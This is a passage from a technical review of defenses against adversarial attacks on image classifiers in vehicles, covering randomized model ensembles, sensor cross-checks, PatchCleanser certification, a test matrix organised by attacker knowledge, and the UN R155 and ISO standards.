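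Existing tests are not much help in judging how well this would work for images. Chen and colleagues tried adaptive attacks on their stateful detector, but the classifier behind it was an ordinary network with 92% clean accuracy. Rashid and Such tested several classifiers with several monitors, but for malware. In most cases, black-box attacks evaded the older monitors more than 60% of the time, only a little less often than with no monitor. Only MalProtect greatly reduced evasion. Adding a monitor therefore doesn't help much unless the monitor suits the data.

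A proper test would run OARS, the attack that learns how far apart to space its queries, against a monitored network with strong adversarial training. If attacking the robust network requires more accurate gradient estimates than widely spaced queries can give, the attack could fail, or it might just take longer.

### Mixtures of adversarially trained models

A defender can also keep several networks and choose one at random for each image. The attacker may know all of them but can't know which one will classify a given image. Early tests with PGD suggested that this raised robust accuracy by about 15 percentage points over a single adversarially trained network. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the gain came from a flaw in those tests.

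The PGD attack in those tests raised the average loss across all the networks. Suppose an image lies 0.8 from the decision boundary of each of two networks, in perpendicular directions, and the L2 budget is 1. Following the average loss moves the image diagonally, about 0.71 toward each boundary, so it crosses neither. If the attacker instead moves the image the full distance toward one boundary, the image crosses it and the system misclassifies the image half the time.

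Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC that avoids this mistake. It takes the networks one at a time, looks for the smallest change to the input that crosses that network's decision boundary, and keeps the change only if the average accuracy doesn't rise. The table gives robust accuracy for pairs of networks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Images | L∞ budget | One adversarially trained network, PGD | Random pair, PGD | Random pair, ARC |
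|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 53.6% | 66.0% | 52.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The random pair was less robust than a single network in every case. Running more PGD wouldn't have revealed this, since ten random restarts on CIFAR-10 left the pair with 63.0% accuracy, slightly more than PGD without restarts did.

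Another experiment shows how much such a defense can depend on the attacker's knowledge. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three networks trained to have different weaknesses. Each correctly classified about 87% of the examples built against the others, but none of those built against itself. When the system chose among the three at random, robust accuracy was 43.4% under PGD and 14.9% under ARC. An attacker with only one of the networks might conclude that the others are very robust, but an attacker with all three can fool the system most of the time.

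*Breaking Transferability of Adversarial Samples with Randomness* (2018) studied the gray-box case, in which the attacker knows one model completely and the defender keeps other models trained on similar data. Choosing a model at random helped more than the other ensembles tested, but it was least effective on traffic signs. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) later derived conditions under which random mixtures of models can help and presented a way to train them. It also acknowledged that strong, practical randomized defenses remained hard to achieve.

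Divided We Fall, the defense that Meymani and Razavi-Far proposed in December 2025, uses randomness only during training. It contains nine networks of the same design, called experts. One starts out on ordinary images, four on FGSM examples of random size and four on PGD examples with a random number of steps. A small gating network then examines each image and gives every expert a weight, and the output is

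y = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · fᵢ(x)

where fᵢ is expert i and wᵢ its weight. After the separate training, all ten networks train together on ordinary and adversarial images. The finished system always gives the same answer for the same image, so ARC's criticism of random choice doesn't apply to it.

On CIFAR-10, the mixture had 91.2% clean accuracy and 64.2% robust accuracy under PGD with 100 steps, three restarts and a budget of 8/255. A single adversarially trained network had 88.0% and 58.1%. But an undefended network still had 37.1% robust accuracy under the same attack, whereas on RobustBench an undefended network falls to 0% at this budget. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that PGD can make undefended networks misclassify every test image. The attack was therefore probably too weak, and the mixture's true robust accuracy may be well below 64.2%.

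Meymani and Razavi-Far computed gradients through the gating network and all nine experts, as an adaptive attacker would. But their "adaptive" PGD differs from ordinary PGD only in a step meant for random defenses, which has no effect on this one. They left transfer and query attacks for later work because they considered white-box results a lower bound. This is true only of the best white-box attack. A test with AutoAttack would be more informative. The mixture also needs about nine times as much computation per image as one expert.

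### Checking the camera against radar and lidar

A sensor cross-check works only if the attacker can't fool two kinds of measurement at once. If an altered image makes the camera network place the car ahead 34 meters too far away, as happened to openpilot's network, a radar distance reading would contradict it. But a sticker on a sign doesn't change the sign's distance or shape, so checking those measurements wouldn't reveal the attack.

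For the same reason, lidar can't distinguish a sign that reads 25 from one that reads 45. It could detect an object where the camera has missed a stop sign, but the car would need another source, such as a map, to check what the sign means. Some cars can't compare camera and lidar data at all. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that Tesla's driving systems deliberately omit lidar and radar.

The car also needs a rule for when its sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can hide an obstacle from the camera with probability 0.8 and from the lidar with probability 0.1, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor detects something, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.08. If it brakes only when both do, he succeeds with probability 0.82. But the first rule makes it easier for an attacker to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there, because he has to fool only one sensor.

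*A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) reports that lidar measurements are harder to attack than images, though attacks on them are becoming more common and sophisticated. Lidar also makes mistakes without an attacker. A surface that absorbs the laser looks like empty space, and heavy rain, fog and snow disrupt the measurements. A car that treated every disagreement between its sensors as an attack would often raise false alarms in bad weather.

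Cross-checks add most against an attacker who can alter only what the camera sees, even if he knows the camera network's weights. The relevant adaptive attack changes both measurements consistently, and Sun and colleagues cite attacks that do this. Feeding both sensors into one network does not replace comparing them. TransFuser combines its sensors this way, and Zeng and colleagues still made it plan bad paths on most images by attacking its camera input. Kim and Kaur conclude that existing defenses for lidar systems are often inadequate.

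### Guarantees that hold whatever the attacker knows

A certified defense avoids the problem of choosing the right adaptive attack, because its guarantee covers every change of a stated kind. Randomized smoothing gives such a guarantee for small L2 changes by classifying many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) gives one for a patch, a small region that the attacker can place anywhere in the image and fill with anything.

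PatchCleanser works with any image classifier:

1. It covers part of the image with a mask, records the classifier's label, and repeats this with 36 masks in different places. At least one mask hides the whole patch.
2. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label.
3. If they disagree, it takes each mask that produced a minority label, adds every other mask in turn, and checks whether the label stays the same.
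4. It returns a minority label that never changes. If there is none, it returns the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels a clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If an attacker adds a patch that mask m hides, the patched image under m is identical to the clean image under m, so adding any second mask still gives the correct label. Step 3 rejects a wrong label from any other mask, because adding m hides the patch and restores the correct label. The final answer is therefore correct, even if the attacker knows the weights, the masks and the whole procedure.

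The masks have to be larger than the patch to leave no gaps. For an image n pixels wide, a patch p pixels wide and k masks in each direction, the distance s between masks and the mask width m are

s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

m = p + s − 1

A patch that covers 2% of a 224-pixel image is about 32 pixels wide. With six masks in each direction, s is 33 and m is 64, so each mask hides about 8% of the picture.

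For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the best version of PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy, less than one percentage point below the same classifier without the defense. Its certified accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method, and fell to 59.0% for a 3% patch. The main drawback is that it took 672 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 9 meters. Using fewer masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%.

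The guarantee applies to one square patch no larger than the engineers planned for. Xiang and colleagues also analyze rectangles and multiple patches, but the engineers have to choose masks for those cases. The size limit matters for road signs because a car may crop the image to the sign before classifying it. A sticker that covers 10% of the sign then covers roughly 10% of the classifier's input.

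PatchCleanser's guarantee does not cover faint changes to every pixel, and the ordinary classifiers that the method uses have little resistance to them. Engineers could replace the classifier with an adversarially trained one, but they would still have no guarantee against an attacker who combined a patch with faint changes elsewhere, because no mask would restore the clean image. The method also depends on comparing labels, so it would need changes before it could protect a model that predicts a steering angle.

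### A test for each level of knowledge

Lopez Pellicer and colleagues score 30 defenses on whether they run in real time, adapt to new threats, produce interpretable results and use resources efficiently. These criteria all matter in a car, but none covers what the attacker knew. Engineers could add that information in a matrix with a row for each defense and a column for each level of attacker knowledge. Each cell below gives a suitable attack for that test.

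| Defense | Surrogate only | Queries only | Surrogate and queries | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | PGD on ordinary and robust surrogates | Square Attack | Queries starting from failed transfers | PGD on an earlier version of the weights | AutoAttack, then an adaptive attack |
| Robust model with query monitoring | Same as above | OARS | OARS starting from failed transfers | Examples from old weights, refined with queries | Attack on a private copy, without the monitor |
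| Mixture of models | PGD on a similar mixture | Square Attack, with repeated queries if the choice is random | Queries starting from failed transfers | Attack on one known member | ARC if the choice is random, otherwise AutoAttack through the gate |
| Sensor cross-check | Sticker designed on a public camera model | Trials on the attacker's own car | Sticker improved through trials | Attack with one sensor's network known | Consistent change to both sensors |
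| PatchCleanser | Certified figure | Certified figure | Certified figure | Certified figure | Certified figure |

Every test in the matrix should use the same images, perturbation budget and query limit. For stickers and sensors, the budget has to limit the size and position of a physical change. Defenses that raise alarms should be set to the same false-alarm rate, and an attack should count as successful only if it causes the wrong output without raising an alarm.

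The summary for each defense should be its lowest robust accuracy. If the five results are 70%, 66%, 52%, 61% and 58%, the summary is 52%, because the average of 61% would describe an attacker who picks a method at random. An attacker with full knowledge could have used the surrogate and queries that produced 52%, so the white-box attack that produced the 58% in the last column was too weak. Engineers would have to improve that attack before they relied on the row.

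### What vehicle security rules ask

UN Regulation 155 makes cybersecurity a condition for approving new types of vehicle in the countries that apply it. Manufacturers have to assess the risks, protect against them and test the protection. The regulation's list of threats includes the extraction of proprietary software from a vehicle, so a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that nobody could obtain a neural network's weights. However, the regulation doesn't prescribe white-box, gray-box or black-box tests for neural networks.

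ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, deals with attacker knowledge more directly. One of its methods rates an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the component that the attacker needs. That knowledge ranges from public to strictly confidential, and needing confidential information lowers the rating.

Such a rating gives the manufacturer credit for secrecy, which is reasonable only if the attacker needs the secret. Engineers who consider only PGD on the car's own network would classify the knowledge an attack requires as strictly confidential. But the hobbyist may be able to cause the same misreading with a public model and his own car. The engineers should therefore rate the easiest route to the misreading, and they can't identify it without testing transfer and hybrid attacks.

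ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It focuses on dangerous behavior caused by errors and limitations in AI components. It doesn't define levels of attacker knowledge for adversarial tests, so manufacturers must decide for themselves which columns of the matrix to fill in.
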